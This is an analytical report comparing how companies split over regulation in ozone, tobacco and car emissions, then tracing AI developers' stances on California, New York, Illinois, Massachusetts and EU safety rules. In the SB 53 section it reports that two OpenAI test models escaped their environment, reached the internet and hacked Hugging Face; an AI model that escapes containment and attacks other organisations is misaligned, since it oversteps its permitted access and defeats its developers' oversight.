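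Lawsuits later forced Philip Morris to release its internal papers, so its reasoning is better documented than in most such cases. In 1998 one of its lawyers, Mark Berlind, wrote a confidential paper recommending a campaign for FDA regulation to preserve the status quo, according to the tobacco-document researcher Landman. The company was still fighting the FDA in court at the time. McDaniel and Malone, in *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco*, searched the archive and concluded that the policy was part of a wider effort to repair an image that was hurting the company's share price, political influence and employee morale. Executives also hoped that regulation would help them in court. They thought some regulation was inevitable, and that accepting it from a Republican Congress was safer than risking a harsher law under a Democratic one.

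Philip Morris also wanted to look better than its competitors. It planned to divide public-health groups and set itself apart from other tobacco companies, according to the University of California, San Francisco's summary of the research, *Study shows Philip Morris pursued tobacco regulation to enhance its image* (2005). In a March 2001 memo, reproduced in part in SourceWatch's *Campaign to Achieve FDA Regulation of Tobacco*, a consultant proposed to "improve perception of Philip Morris, as compared to other tobacco companies". A company with this aim benefits when its competitors oppose the rule, because it looks more responsible than they do.

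Philip Morris's support was conditional. Its chief lobbyist reported telling congressional staff that the company would do everything in its power to kill any bill that didn't limit damages claims under state law. The bills that followed were a compromise between Philip Morris and the leading anti-smoking groups. Versions passed the Senate in 2004 and the House in 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Tobacco Regulation* (2009), and Congress enacted the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act in June 2009. The act allowed the FDA to set standards for cigarettes, restrict their advertising and reduce their nicotine, but not to ban cigarettes or cut their nicotine to zero.

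Most of the tobacco industry opposed the legislation. Philip Morris's parent, Altria, was the only tobacco company to endorse the 2004 bill (Sumner, 2005, *Permissive nicotine regulation as a complement to traditional tobacco control*). Critics called a similar bill the "Marlboro monopoly act" after Philip Morris's main brand. A spokesman for R.J. Reynolds, which makes Camel, called the legislation the most anti-competitive bill Congress had passed in decades (Convenience Store News, *Where There's Smoke, There's Ire*). Once it was law, Reynolds, Lorillard and several smaller companies sued to block parts of it. Philip Morris is not among the plaintiffs listed in the FDA's *Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2009), although the company's chairman had told Congress that some of the marketing provisions might violate free speech.

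Philip Morris's competitors had a clear reason to object to limits on advertising, which tend to freeze market shares. Philip Morris had about 51% of the US market and Reynolds about 28%, according to Investor's Business Daily. Smokers already know Marlboro, and a smaller brand has difficulty persuading them to switch without advertising. An analyst quoted by Oneindia (2007) said that Reynolds didn't want "the clock to stop" with Camel at 10% of the market.

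Barker finds this argument weaker than it looks. Advertising limits would probably also shrink the whole market, and the largest seller has the most sales to lose. If the limits reduced total sales by 4%, Philip Morris would need its share to rise from 50% to about 52% to sell as many cigarettes as before, though it would also save money on advertising. The 1998 settlement had already closed off most ways of advertising cigarettes, and the First Amendment restricted how much further the FDA could go. Barker concludes that the industry's split "remains a mystery".

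Requiring approval for new products gives the market leader a more durable advantage. Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks (2009), in *Compromise or Capitulation?*, explain that the law required FDA approval for new tobacco products but exempted everything on sale by February 15, 2007. Established brands could stay on sale without review, while a competitor needed approval for a new cigarette, even if it was less harmful. Glantz et al. argue that even a perfect public health law would have helped Philip Morris, because regulation tends to preserve existing market positions and Philip Morris held the best one.

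Some people came to believe that the company's policy had really changed, including the American Lung Association's chief lobbyist, who had been cynical at first. Altria itself said that supporting the law would strengthen its reputation as the most responsible manufacturer. This is close to the reasoning in its private papers, which, at least as these researchers describe them, are mostly about reputation, lawsuits and political timing. The claim that Philip Morris wanted to lock in its market share comes mainly from competitors, financial analysts and critics of the bill. It may still be right, since company lawyers had good reason to keep such a motive out of writing, and Berlind's "status quo" could cover market share too. But the documents support the reputational explanation better, and it also fits the dates. Philip Morris was already the market leader when it went to court against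 the FDA, but by the time it supported the law, its reputation and legal position had collapsed.

### Cars: the 2019 settlement with California

The Clean Air Act allows California to set its own vehicle-emission standards if the EPA grants it a waiver, and lets other states copy them. By 2019 about a dozen had done so. Together with California they made up roughly a third of the US car market, too much for a large manufacturer to ignore. The Obama administration had avoided a conflict by agreeing with California and the industry on national standards that tightened emissions limits by about 5% a year for models up to 2025. In 2018 the Trump administration proposed to freeze the standards at their 2020 level and revoke California's waiver.

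In July 2019, Ford, Honda, Volkswagen and BMW split from other carmakers. Under terms announced by the California Air Resources Board, they would cut the average emissions of their new cars nationwide by 3.7% a year from 2022 to 2026 and would not challenge California's authority. That October, General Motors (GM), Toyota and Fiat Chrysler joined a coalition that asked to intervene on the federal government's side in the court case over the waiver. They defended federal power to set a single national standard but did not endorse the freeze.

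The four companies faced years of litigation that might leave them with one set of rules in California and its allied states and another everywhere else. Carmakers plan models several years ahead, so they would have had to commit money before knowing which rules applied. They hedged, in Meckling's sense, by settling with California on a known target that was easier than the Obama standards and gave extra credit for electric cars. If California won in court, they would already have an agreement with it, and if it lost, they would have promised only somewhat more than the law required.

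Compliance costs poorly explain which carmakers sided with California. Honda had one of the most efficient fleets in the country, so its choice fits Kennard's model. But according to the EPA, Ford's 2018 models had slightly lower average fuel economy than GM's and much lower than Toyota's. On cost alone, Toyota should have been more likely than Ford to side with California. Volkswagen had its own reason to avoid a fight, because it had admitted in 2015 to cheating on US emissions tests.

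The federal government and California both tried to influence the companies. In August 2019 *The New York Times* reported that the White House had pressed Toyota, GM and Fiat Chrysler to stand by the president's plan. The Justice Department opened an antitrust inquiry into the four companies that had settled, and dropped it five months later. California stopped buying state vehicles from manufacturers that did not recognise its authority. So a company's position in 2019 partly reflected which government it was more afraid of offending and how long it expected that government to stay in power.

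GM's reversal supports this reading. On November 23, 2020, less than three weeks after Joe Biden won the presidential election, its chief executive, Mary Barra, wrote to environmental groups that GM was leaving the court case and urged other carmakers to follow. The election mattered more than GM's plans for electric cars, because it meant that the federal government would soon stop defending the policy and GM would have been left arguing against both Washington and California. A maker of electric cars does gain from limits on petrol ones, and four days before the letter GM had raised its planned spending on electric and self-driving vehicles to $27 billion by 2025. But it had announced a $20 billion version of the same plan in March 2020 and stayed in the case for another eight months. Toyota and Fiat Chrysler, by then part of Stellantis, withdrew in February 2021.

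The companies' agreement with California did not last either. In 2022 the state adopted a much stricter rule, requiring zero-emission vehicles to make up 35% of new-car sales for the 2026 model year and all of them by 2035. Electric cars were only about 8% of US sales in 2024. In May 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that GM was asking its employees to lobby senators against the rule. The industry's main trade association, whose members include GM, Ford, Toyota and Volkswagen, also wanted it repealed, and Congress cancelled the waiver that allowed it that spring. The chief executives of Ford and Stellantis attended President Trump's announcement in December 2025 of a plan to loosen fuel-economy standards. The EPA repealed its greenhouse-gas standards for vehicles in February 2026.

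Ford and GM had ended up on the same side, though neither had simply returned to an old position. In the 2019 settlement, Ford agreed to steadily improve the cars it already sold, whereas California's later rule would have required it to sell cars that most of its customers were not yet buying. Tesla was the notable exception, having asked the EPA in 2025 to keep the federal standards. It makes only electric cars, and in 2024 it earned about $2.8 billion by selling regulatory credits, largely to manufacturers that would otherwise have missed their targets.

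### Conditions common to the splits

The table compares the circumstances of each company or group when it broke ranks.

| | Ozone, 1986 | Tobacco, 2000 | Cars, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who moved | DuPont | Philip Morris | Ford, Honda, Volkswagen, BMW |
| Was it the market leader? | Yes | Yes | No; GM, the largest US seller, took the other side |
| Did regulation look likely anyway? | Yes, from the EPA | Yes, in its executives' view | Uncertain; it depended on the courts and the next election |
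| What was going wrong? | Low profits on CFCs | Lawsuits, falling share price, bad reputation | Risk of two conflicting sets of rules |
| Advantage over competitors under the rule | Research and capital for substitutes | Best-known brand; existing products exempt | Clear for Honda, doubtful for Ford |
| Was the rule milder than the one it feared? | Yes | Yes | Yes, compared with the Obama standards |
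| How long did the split last? | About a year | At least nine years | About a year and a half |

In all three cases, the companies accepted a milder rule than they might otherwise have faced. Two of the three cases involved a market leader. DuPont clearly had a commercial advantage over competitors and Philip Morris probably did, but it isn't clear that all four carmakers did.

These patterns are weaker evidence than they appear, because the ozone, tobacco and car cases were all chosen because the industry split. They can't show what causes a split, since the same conditions may be just as common in industries that stayed united. Many market leaders with troubled businesses have presumably faced likely regulation and fought it alongside their competitors, without anyone writing a case study about it.

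Market leadership can't explain when DuPont and Philip Morris switched from opposing regulation to supporting it, because both led their markets before and after the switch. In 1980, DuPont already dominated the CFC market and profits were already poor, yet it organised the opposition to new limits the EPA was proposing. Philip Morris led the cigarette market when it joined its competitors' lawsuit against the FDA. The tobacco industry also fought the ban on smoking on aircraft, which Congress began to impose in 1988. Market leadership may still help to explain why these two companies changed sides and their smaller competitors did not.

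An industry can also unite in favour of regulation. Barker contrasts tobacco with the US railroads, whose leading companies almost all supported the creation of a federal regulator in 1887. They had been ruining one another with price wars and had repeatedly failed to end them by agreement, so each stood to gain from a regulator that steadied prices. Philip Morris's competitors saw no such benefit in the tobacco law, which they expected to keep them behind Philip Morris. The railroads were under strong public pressure and thought regulation inevitable, just as DuPont and Philip Morris later did, but they did not split. Pressure may therefore be what leads companies to negotiate over regulation, while the way a particular rule divides the gains and losses determines whether they take the same side.

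## Which AI companies backed or fought which state and European rules?

AI developers first split openly in 2024, over a binding safety bill in California. Since then they have faced four more state measures and a European code of practice. Some of these rules changed so much before a vote that a company could oppose one version and welcome a later one without changing its mind, so a company's position is hard to interpret without the date and the version of the text.

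### SB 1047, the California bill that failed

The final version of State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. A developer would have had to follow a written safety protocol, be able to shut its model down completely, hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents within 72 hours. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", broadly meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, the state attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model (about $10 million for the cheapest model covered), and up to 30% for a repeat violation.

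In its first letter, in July 2024, Anthropic said it would support the bill if it was amended. In August legislators made several of the changes it wanted. They dropped a planned state agency and limited the attorney general's power to sue over poor safety practices before any harm had occurred. On August 21 Anthropic sent Newsom a cautiously favourable letter, but wrote that it was not certain the benefits outweighed the costs and that parts of the bill still seemed concerning or ambiguous.

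OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener, also dated August 21. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, argued there that the federal government should regulate frontier models because of their importance to national security and competitiveness. At least one published table wrongly lists OpenAI as a supporter, possibly because the company supported a different California bill in August, on labelling AI-generated content.

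Google registered as "oppose unless amended". According to the Future of Life Institute, Google argued that pre-release testing and state oversight could fragment regulation. In a letter of June 25, Meta registered "concerns", a label outside the usual scale. The closest match is "oppose unless amended", because the institute describes Meta as lobbying against the bill and asking for more flexible rules aligned with federal policy. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted on August 26 that California should probably pass the bill. His post is the only evidence of xAI's position.

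Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of how people used them, even though smaller models might be just as dangerous.

### The EU's AI Act and its code of practice

The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2025. Each developer must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer of such a model must also test it, reduce any risks found, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

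The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to restrict or withdraw a model. These powers were due to begin in August 2026.

Several developers tried to weaken the EU's AI rules during drafting. The Future of Life Institute records that Google lobbied in 2022 and 2023 against classing general-purpose models as high-risk, and that Meta sought exemptions for open-source systems. OpenAI argued that models such as GPT-4 should not face strict duties unless someone adapted them for a particular use. The institute found no public information on Anthropic's position. Mistral lobbied the French government, which joined Germany and Italy in November 2023 in resisting binding rules for general-purpose models.

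The code of practice gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. It was finalised on July 10, 2025, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses must still comply with the Act and show that it does in some other way.

The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A company that signs it agrees to write a safety framework, send the Commission a report on each model, and have independent outside evaluators test the model. The company can skip the outside testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

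| Company | Response to the code, summer 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI | Signed all three chapters |
| xAI | Signed only the safety and security chapter |
| Meta | Refused to sign |

Mistral and OpenAI were the first to commit to signing the code, within about a day of its publication. A week earlier, Mistral's chief executive had joined other European executives in asking the EU to delay parts of the Act for two years. Google announced on July 30 that it would sign, but warned that the Act and the code could slow the development of AI in Europe. xAI said it supported AI safety but considered the copyright provisions an overreach. Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, announced on July 18 that Meta would not sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the Commission's initial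 list of signatories.

A signature is weaker evidence of a company's preferences than endorsing a bill, because the signatories would have had to obey the Act anyway. Meta's refusal and xAI's partial signature are more informative, since both companies gave up an easier way to show compliance.

### SB 53, California's second attempt

In 2025 Wiener returned with SB 53, which requires disclosure but does not restrict releases. Legislators narrowed the bill to meet its opponents' objections. According to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 53 APCP Analysis* (2025), they dropped the audits, which would have begun in 2030, and raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covered.

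Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on September 8, 2025, before the legislature's final vote. In an August letter to Newsom, OpenAI asked California to treat a developer as compliant with state rules if it had signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon took no side in their own names while the bill was pending. After it passed, Meta called it a step in the right direction that left room for improvement. Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and the new law took effect in January 2026.

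OpenAI later asked California to strengthen SB 53. In late July 2026, two models it was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the incident fell outside the state's disclosure rules and that OpenAI revealed it voluntarily. On August 21, OpenAI proposed extending the law to models still in training or evaluation and requiring developers to monitor them for serious incidents. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

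OpenAI was the first major developer to ask for changes to the law, according to Constantin. It proposed a narrow definition of an incident, covering conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise that organisation's confidential information. This definition closely matches the Hugging Face hack but would leave out many other ways a developer might lose control of a model.

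### RAISE, before and after the governor's changes

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. This version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. It would have forbidden a developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have. A first violation could cost up to $10 million and later ones up to $30 million.

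Trade associations led the opposition. The Future of Life Institute reports that CCIA and Tech:NYC, a local industry group, urged Governor Kathy Hochul to veto the bill. They argued that it could conflict with federal policy and restricted AI development too broadly. Google and Meta both had links to the associations. The AI Alliance, another group with ties to Meta, also wrote to state leaders opposing the bill. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who led its policy work, publicly criticised the June text, but the company took no formal position on it.

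Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to replace much of it with language close to SB 53's. The amended version keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and applies its main duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The amendments also remove the ban on releasing dangerous models and lower the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support when Hochul signed, and both called for federal legislation. The law takes effect in January 2027.

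Accounts differ on whether New York still requires an audit. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports, as CSIS does, that legislators removed the requirement after months of negotiation. The Springfield Business Journal reports that New York requires a single audit, when a developer becomes large enough for the law to cover it. The first account is more likely right, because *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, treats mandatory audits as a distinctive feature of the Illinois law.

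### SB 315, the Illinois audit law

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. Its definitions and thresholds closely follow those in the California and New York laws, and its main addition is a yearly compliance audit. The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million (Greenberg Traurig, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, 2026). The act also prevents Illinois cities and counties from regulating AI themselves, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

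The maximum penalties under the Illinois law are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026), the same as in New York. The Illinois law takes effect in January 2027, and the audits begin a year later.

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill as it went through the legislature, according to the Springfield Business Journal. TechNet, which represents Google and others, objected to the audits. Its representative Ninia Linero told a committee on May 20 that private auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements without established national standards. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, the technology lobby campaigned fiercely against the bill, but Anthropic and OpenAI did not take part. The other large developers made no known statements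 of their own.

OpenAI's support for SB 315 was a clear change from 2024, when it opposed California's SB 1047, which also required yearly audits. But SB 1047 would have forbidden the release of dangerous models and set much larger penalties, so the change does not show that OpenAI would now accept a bill like it.

### Massachusetts and the independent evaluators

Massachusetts legislators considered two different AI proposals within a few days in July 2026. The first was part of the Massachusetts Senate's large economic development bill, *Senate No. 3178*. It had much the same duties as SB 53 and the same thresholds. Its penalties matched those in Illinois, but it required no audit or outside evaluation.

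On July 23 Senator Rush offered an amendment, the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), that added regular risk reports, a yearly compliance audit and independent model evaluations to large developers' duties. The Senate passed the bill just after midnight the next day as part of a $575.4 million borrowing package, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026).

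The text that passed, the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3228*, requires a developer to have an independent evaluation at least once every 120 days, or about every four months. Some accounts say every six months, but that interval applies to the developer's own risk report, which it must update at least every 180 days. The developer must also engage an outside evaluator within 30 days of publishing each report, and the 120-day limit applies "in any event."

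Evaluators would assess each type of catastrophic risk and whether a model can automate AI research. They would have access to the developer's most capable models and unredacted versions of its published documents. They would review the developer's latest risk report, state where they disagreed, and publish their findings, subject to limited redactions. Anthropic had proposed much the same access and right to disagree in its June framework. The developer could pay evaluators at market rates, but payment could not depend on the result.

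Massachusetts could not use an evaluation to halt AI development, as Ryan (2026) points out in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*. Even the fines may be hard to apply, because the Senate left the penalty clause unchanged when it adopted the amendment. The clause covers missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and breaches of a developer's own framework, but does not mention failing to hire an evaluator. The attorney general might have to base a case on the missing report instead.

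According to Ryan, Anthropic backed the Massachusetts version with evaluators and called it "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". OpenAI has no documented endorsement of either version in July, but that month it endorsed the approach taken by California, New York and Illinois. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) wrote on July 15 that other states should mirror those three states' laws, with safety frameworks, incident reporting and independent audits.

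In that statement, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, argued that states should not have to conduct highly technical reviews that federal experts could do better, though he did not mention Massachusetts. Eight days later, the Rush amendment proposed requiring technical reviews under state law, though private evaluators would conduct them. The original Massachusetts text was closer to what OpenAI wanted, and it required slightly less than OpenAI's own list because it did not include audits.

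On August 18 and 19, OpenAI wrote to Massachusetts Senator Barry Finegold, who sponsored the AI provisions, and to the committee negotiating the final bill to object and ask the state to copy Illinois, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026). OpenAI's position is best classed as "oppose unless amended" because it proposed an alternative instead of asking for no law.

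The company said the evaluations would delay cybersecurity models that could protect against the risks legislators feared. Donnie Fowler, who runs its state policy work, told Ryan that an Illinois audit was like a yearly car inspection, whereas the Massachusetts evaluations were like taking the engine apart and rebuilding it every few months. The comparison exaggerates what the text requires, since evaluators would test a finished model and review documents. But a developer that releases models every few weeks would have an evaluation under way for much of the year.

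By early September Google also opposed the evaluators, The Information reported. Two trade associations, CCIA and the Software and Information Industry Association, had opposed the AI section in a July letter, *CCIA and SIIA Comments on MA H 5227 Section 106* (Sepe and Wilson, 2026). The letter uses the section number from before the Senate vote, so they were probably objecting to the lighter text.

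OpenAI supported some forms of outside assessment. In September it backed four California bills, including one that would create a framework for independent safety assessments and another that would set standards for AI auditors, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. OpenAI and Google had also signed the EU code, which provides for outside evaluators but allows exceptions that the Massachusetts text does not.

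In early December, negotiators from the two chambers, who had received the bill on July 30, had still not settled the Massachusetts provision. The House version, which passed 148–2 on July 8, lacks the provision. Mendelsohn reports that Finegold was one of the six negotiators, and that as of December 3 the House's budget chairman doubted legislators would finish all twelve bills then in negotiation, while his Senate counterpart was optimistic. Governor Maura Healey, whose original proposal did not include the AI rules, would also have to accept them.

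### The positions compared

The table gives each company's own position while the rule was pending. If a company spoke only when the governor signed the bill, the table gives its position then. An asterisk marks a silent company with known ties to an association that opposed the bill. Companies without an asterisk may also have such ties.

| Company | SB 1047 (CA, 2024) | EU code (2025) | SB 53 (CA, 2025) | RAISE (NY, 2025) | SB 315 (IL, 2026) | Evaluators (MA, 2026) |
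|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Support if amended, then neutral | Signed | Support | Neutral, then support | Support | Support |
| OpenAI | Oppose | Signed | Oppose (inferred) | Silent, then support | Support | Oppose unless amended |
| Google | Oppose unless amended | Signed | Silent* | Silent* | Silent* | Oppose |
| Meta | Oppose unless amended | Refused | Silent* | Silent* | Silent | Silent* |
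| Microsoft | Neutral or silent | Signed | Silent | Silent* | Silent | Silent |
| Amazon | Neutral or silent | Signed | Silent* | Silent* | Silent | Silent* |
| xAI | Support (Musk's post) | Signed one chapter | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| **Outcome** | Vetoed | In use | Law | Law, after changes | Law | In negotiation |

Anthropic supported more of the state measures than any other company and was the only one to support the Massachusetts evaluators. It did not fully endorse the two bills that would have restricted the release of dangerous models, SB 1047 and the first version of RAISE. OpenAI's position varied most from rule to rule. It opposed SB 1047, probably opposed SB 53, supported the New York and Illinois laws once they were in place or on their way to passing, and then resisted the Massachusetts evaluators.

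Google has not publicly endorsed any of the five state measures, and it opposed the two that would have gone furthest beyond disclosure. Meta spoke against SB 1047 and the EU code in its own name, but on the other state bills it either let its associations speak or said nothing. Microsoft and Amazon signed the EU code and took no public side on any of the state measures. xAI's only recorded support for a state measure was for SB 1047, the strictest of the five. It made no known statement on the milder bills that followed.

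In 21 of the 35 pairings of seven companies and five state measures, the company took no known public side in its own name. Anthropic and OpenAI account for ten of the other 14. Five companies took public positions on SB 1047, three on the Massachusetts evaluators measure, and two each on SB 53, RAISE and SB 315.

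## Do market leaders favour safety rules?

Critics of AI regulation often argue that the leading companies want it because it keeps smaller ones out. Their argument depends on fixed compliance costs, which are the same however much a company sells. Macedoni and Weinberger model a rule that raises every firm's fixed costs. The least productive firms leave the market because they can't cover the higher costs, and the survivors gain from the weaker competition. In the model, large firms therefore lobby for stricter rules when the main cost is fixed, but no firm lobbies for a rule that raises only the cost of each unit.

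Macedoni and Weinberger's lobbying data fit the model, although Kennard found no effect of market share in her climate data. The link between size and support was strongest in concentrated industries and in those with high regulatory costs, and both seem to describe frontier AI. But Macedoni and Weinberger also found that firms with more fixed capital and more debt tended to oppose regulation, especially if they could not easily put their assets to another use. Several large AI companies have spent enormous sums on data centres. By these findings, their size would make them more likely to support regulation, but their fixed capital would make them more likely to oppose it.

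### What an audit costs, and who is exempt

Suppose a yearly audit costs $10 million. A developer with annual revenue of $500 million would spend 2% of it on the audit, while one with $68 billion would spend about 0.015%. The larger revenue is realistic, since Anthropic's was running at about $65 billion a year in August 2026, according to figures cited in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026).

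The Illinois audit law, like the heavier duties in California and New York, applies only to companies with revenue above $500 million. Without that threshold, a start-up with revenue of $50 million would have to spend 20% of it on the same audit, which might well put it out of business. Because it is exempt, the start-up is, in Kennard's terms, like a foreign competitor that the rule does not reach. A market leader that wanted to shut out start-ups would ask for a low threshold or none.

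Compute thresholds protect small companies less directly, since a young company can train a very large model before it has much revenue. But such a company has already spent far more on training than an audit would cost. California's failed SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, ten times the price of the audit in this example. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, argued that high training costs and low running costs were already pushing the most advanced part of the market towards natural monopoly, even without regulation. They expected intense competition among less advanced models, most of which the thresholds exempt.

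The entry-barrier argument is stronger for companies just above the threshold. A developer with $500 million in revenue and a 10% profit margin would spend a fifth of its profit on the audit. A fixed compute threshold also covers more developers each year as training runs grow.

Two trade associations that represent large technology companies, CCIA and SIIA, opposed a Massachusetts House amendment on audits in July 2026 rather than treating audits as a form of protection. The amendment would have required yearly audits of large frontier developers from January 2027, and the associations cited "significant practical and implementation concerns" (CCIA and SIIA, 2026).

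### Mattel and the toy-testing law

A 2008 US toy law is a better example for the critics. In 2007 several dozen companies recalled toys contaminated with lead. Six of the recalls, covering more than 2 million toys, involved Mattel, the country's largest toy maker, and its subsidiary Fisher-Price. Congress responded with the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act, which set strict limits on lead and required makers of children's products to have independent laboratories test them.

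The act contained an exception for laboratories that a manufacturer owned but kept separate from the rest of its business. Mattel had pushed hard for it, according to Claims Journal (2009). The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) had to find that each laboratory protected consumers at least as well as an outside one would, had procedures to shield its results from company pressure, and let staff report such pressure confidentially. The commission approved seven Mattel laboratories in 2009 and two more in April 2010. According to the CPSC, it approved two belonging to other companies at the same time.

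Small companies had no laboratories of their own to put forward. Jill Chuckas, who owned the business Crafty Baby, said the exemption was unfair because Mattel's laboratories "were the ones that didn't catch the problems to begin with" (Kerr, 2010, *Mattel can use own labs for safety tests*). Mattel blamed outside vendors for the recalls.

Reason's *Plastic Politics*, a libertarian account of the affair, overstates two details. It says Mattel spent $1 million lobbying for the exception, but that was roughly what the company spent on all its federal lobbying in 2008. It also says compulsory outside testing began for small competitors just as Mattel won its approval, but the commission had postponed enforcement for many products until early 2011. Kerr did find that many companies were already paying for tests because retailers demanded them.

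Testing still burdened small makers. CPSC's *Regulatory Flexibility Act Review of Testing and Labeling Regulations*, a staff study from 2021, describes a maker of wooden toys with about 1,000 products that had expected to pay $1 million for each round of tests. The company cut the bill to about $50,000 by testing shared components once instead of testing every finished toy, but it dropped many low-volume products because of testing costs. An adviser to home-based businesses told the commission that tests costing $100 to $300 could exceed 30% of a maker's annual revenue. Some small suppliers of custom-made cribs left the market.

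In 2011, Congress let the smallest manufacturers skip some outside tests. According to the *Small Batch Manufacturer's Registry Information*, the exemption applied to companies with revenue of no more than $1 million, for products they made in quantities of no more than 7,500 units a year. About 2,300 businesses had registered by 2019. CPSC staff noted that testing could still be a significant cost for the many manufacturers that were too big to qualify but small by the government's usual standards.

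Mattel benefited from the exception, but there is little sign that it wanted the law, which Congress passed because of recalls like Mattel's. A market leader can dislike a rule and still benefit from its details. In AI, the detail to watch is who may act as the auditor, because a developer allowed to use its own staff would have the advantage Mattel had. Illinois requires an independent auditor. Its revenue threshold also gave small developers relief from the start, while toy makers waited three years for similar relief.

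### Three meanings of "market position"

A company may be a market leader because its models are among the best, because it earns most of its money from AI, or because customers can get its models only through the company. The table shows these three traits separately for five developers, along with each developer's response to a July 2026 letter defending open-weight models.

| Company | Among the frontier leaders? | Mainly an AI business? | Release | Signed the letter? |
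|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Closed | No |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Mostly closed | Yes, within days |
| Google | Yes | No | Mostly closed | Yes, within days |
| Meta | No | No | Many open | Yes, at publication |
| Mistral | No | Yes | Many open | Yes, at publication |

Being at the frontier seems to make a company more willing to accept outside testing in principle. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compared proposals that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published in the summer of 2026, and found that all three wanted outsiders to examine frontier models before release. They disagreed about who should have final authority. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind preferred an industry-funded body whose reviews would be voluntary at first, and Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed a US-led international forum.

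Market rank is a weak predictor of a company's position on specific bills, though. OpenAI was the clear market leader in mid-2023, according to Vipra and Korinek, and was still one of three leaders in 2026. During that time it called for licensing, opposed SB 1047 and supported the Illinois audits.

Dependence on AI revenue better predicts which companies will take a public position. Anthropic and OpenAI, the two specialised labs, took most of the public positions on the state measures, while Google and Amazon, which have other businesses to protect, more often let their trade associations respond. But dependence does not predict which side a specialised lab will take. A delayed launch hurts such a lab more because it has no advertising or retail business to fall back on, but it also has more to gain if regulation makes customers trust AI.

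### Why open release makes some duties hard to meet

A developer of an open-weight model can test it before release, publish a safety framework and hire an auditor, just as a closed developer can. A closed developer runs its model on servers it controls or can cut off, so it can also watch for misuse, add safeguards and withdraw access after release. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can do none of this for their copies, and users can retrain a copy to remove its safeguards.

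An order to withdraw an open model would stop new downloads from the developer but leave existing copies running. Incident reporting is also less complete, because the developer may never learn what happened. Evaluation before release is also harder, because it must consider what the model could do after someone has altered it. A developer of open models therefore has more reason to resist blocking powers and continuing duties than to resist disclosure rules.

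Meta's record mostly fits this. It spoke against SB 1047 and refused to sign the EU code of practice. Mistral also publishes model weights but signed all three chapters of the code, so open release does not determine a company's position.

### The open-weight letter of July 2026

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that Axios' *AI's manifesto war* described as reaching frontier-level performance. The Trump administration was soon reported to be reviving a push to ban Chinese models. Four days later, on July 24, Nvidia and Microsoft led a group of companies in publishing a letter urging Washington to avoid "premature restrictions on open models".

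Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists 25 original signatories, including Meta, Mistral, IBM, Hugging Face and the investor Andreessen Horowitz. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were not among them. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* concluded that these three companies sold closed models and would gain most from a crackdown on open ones.

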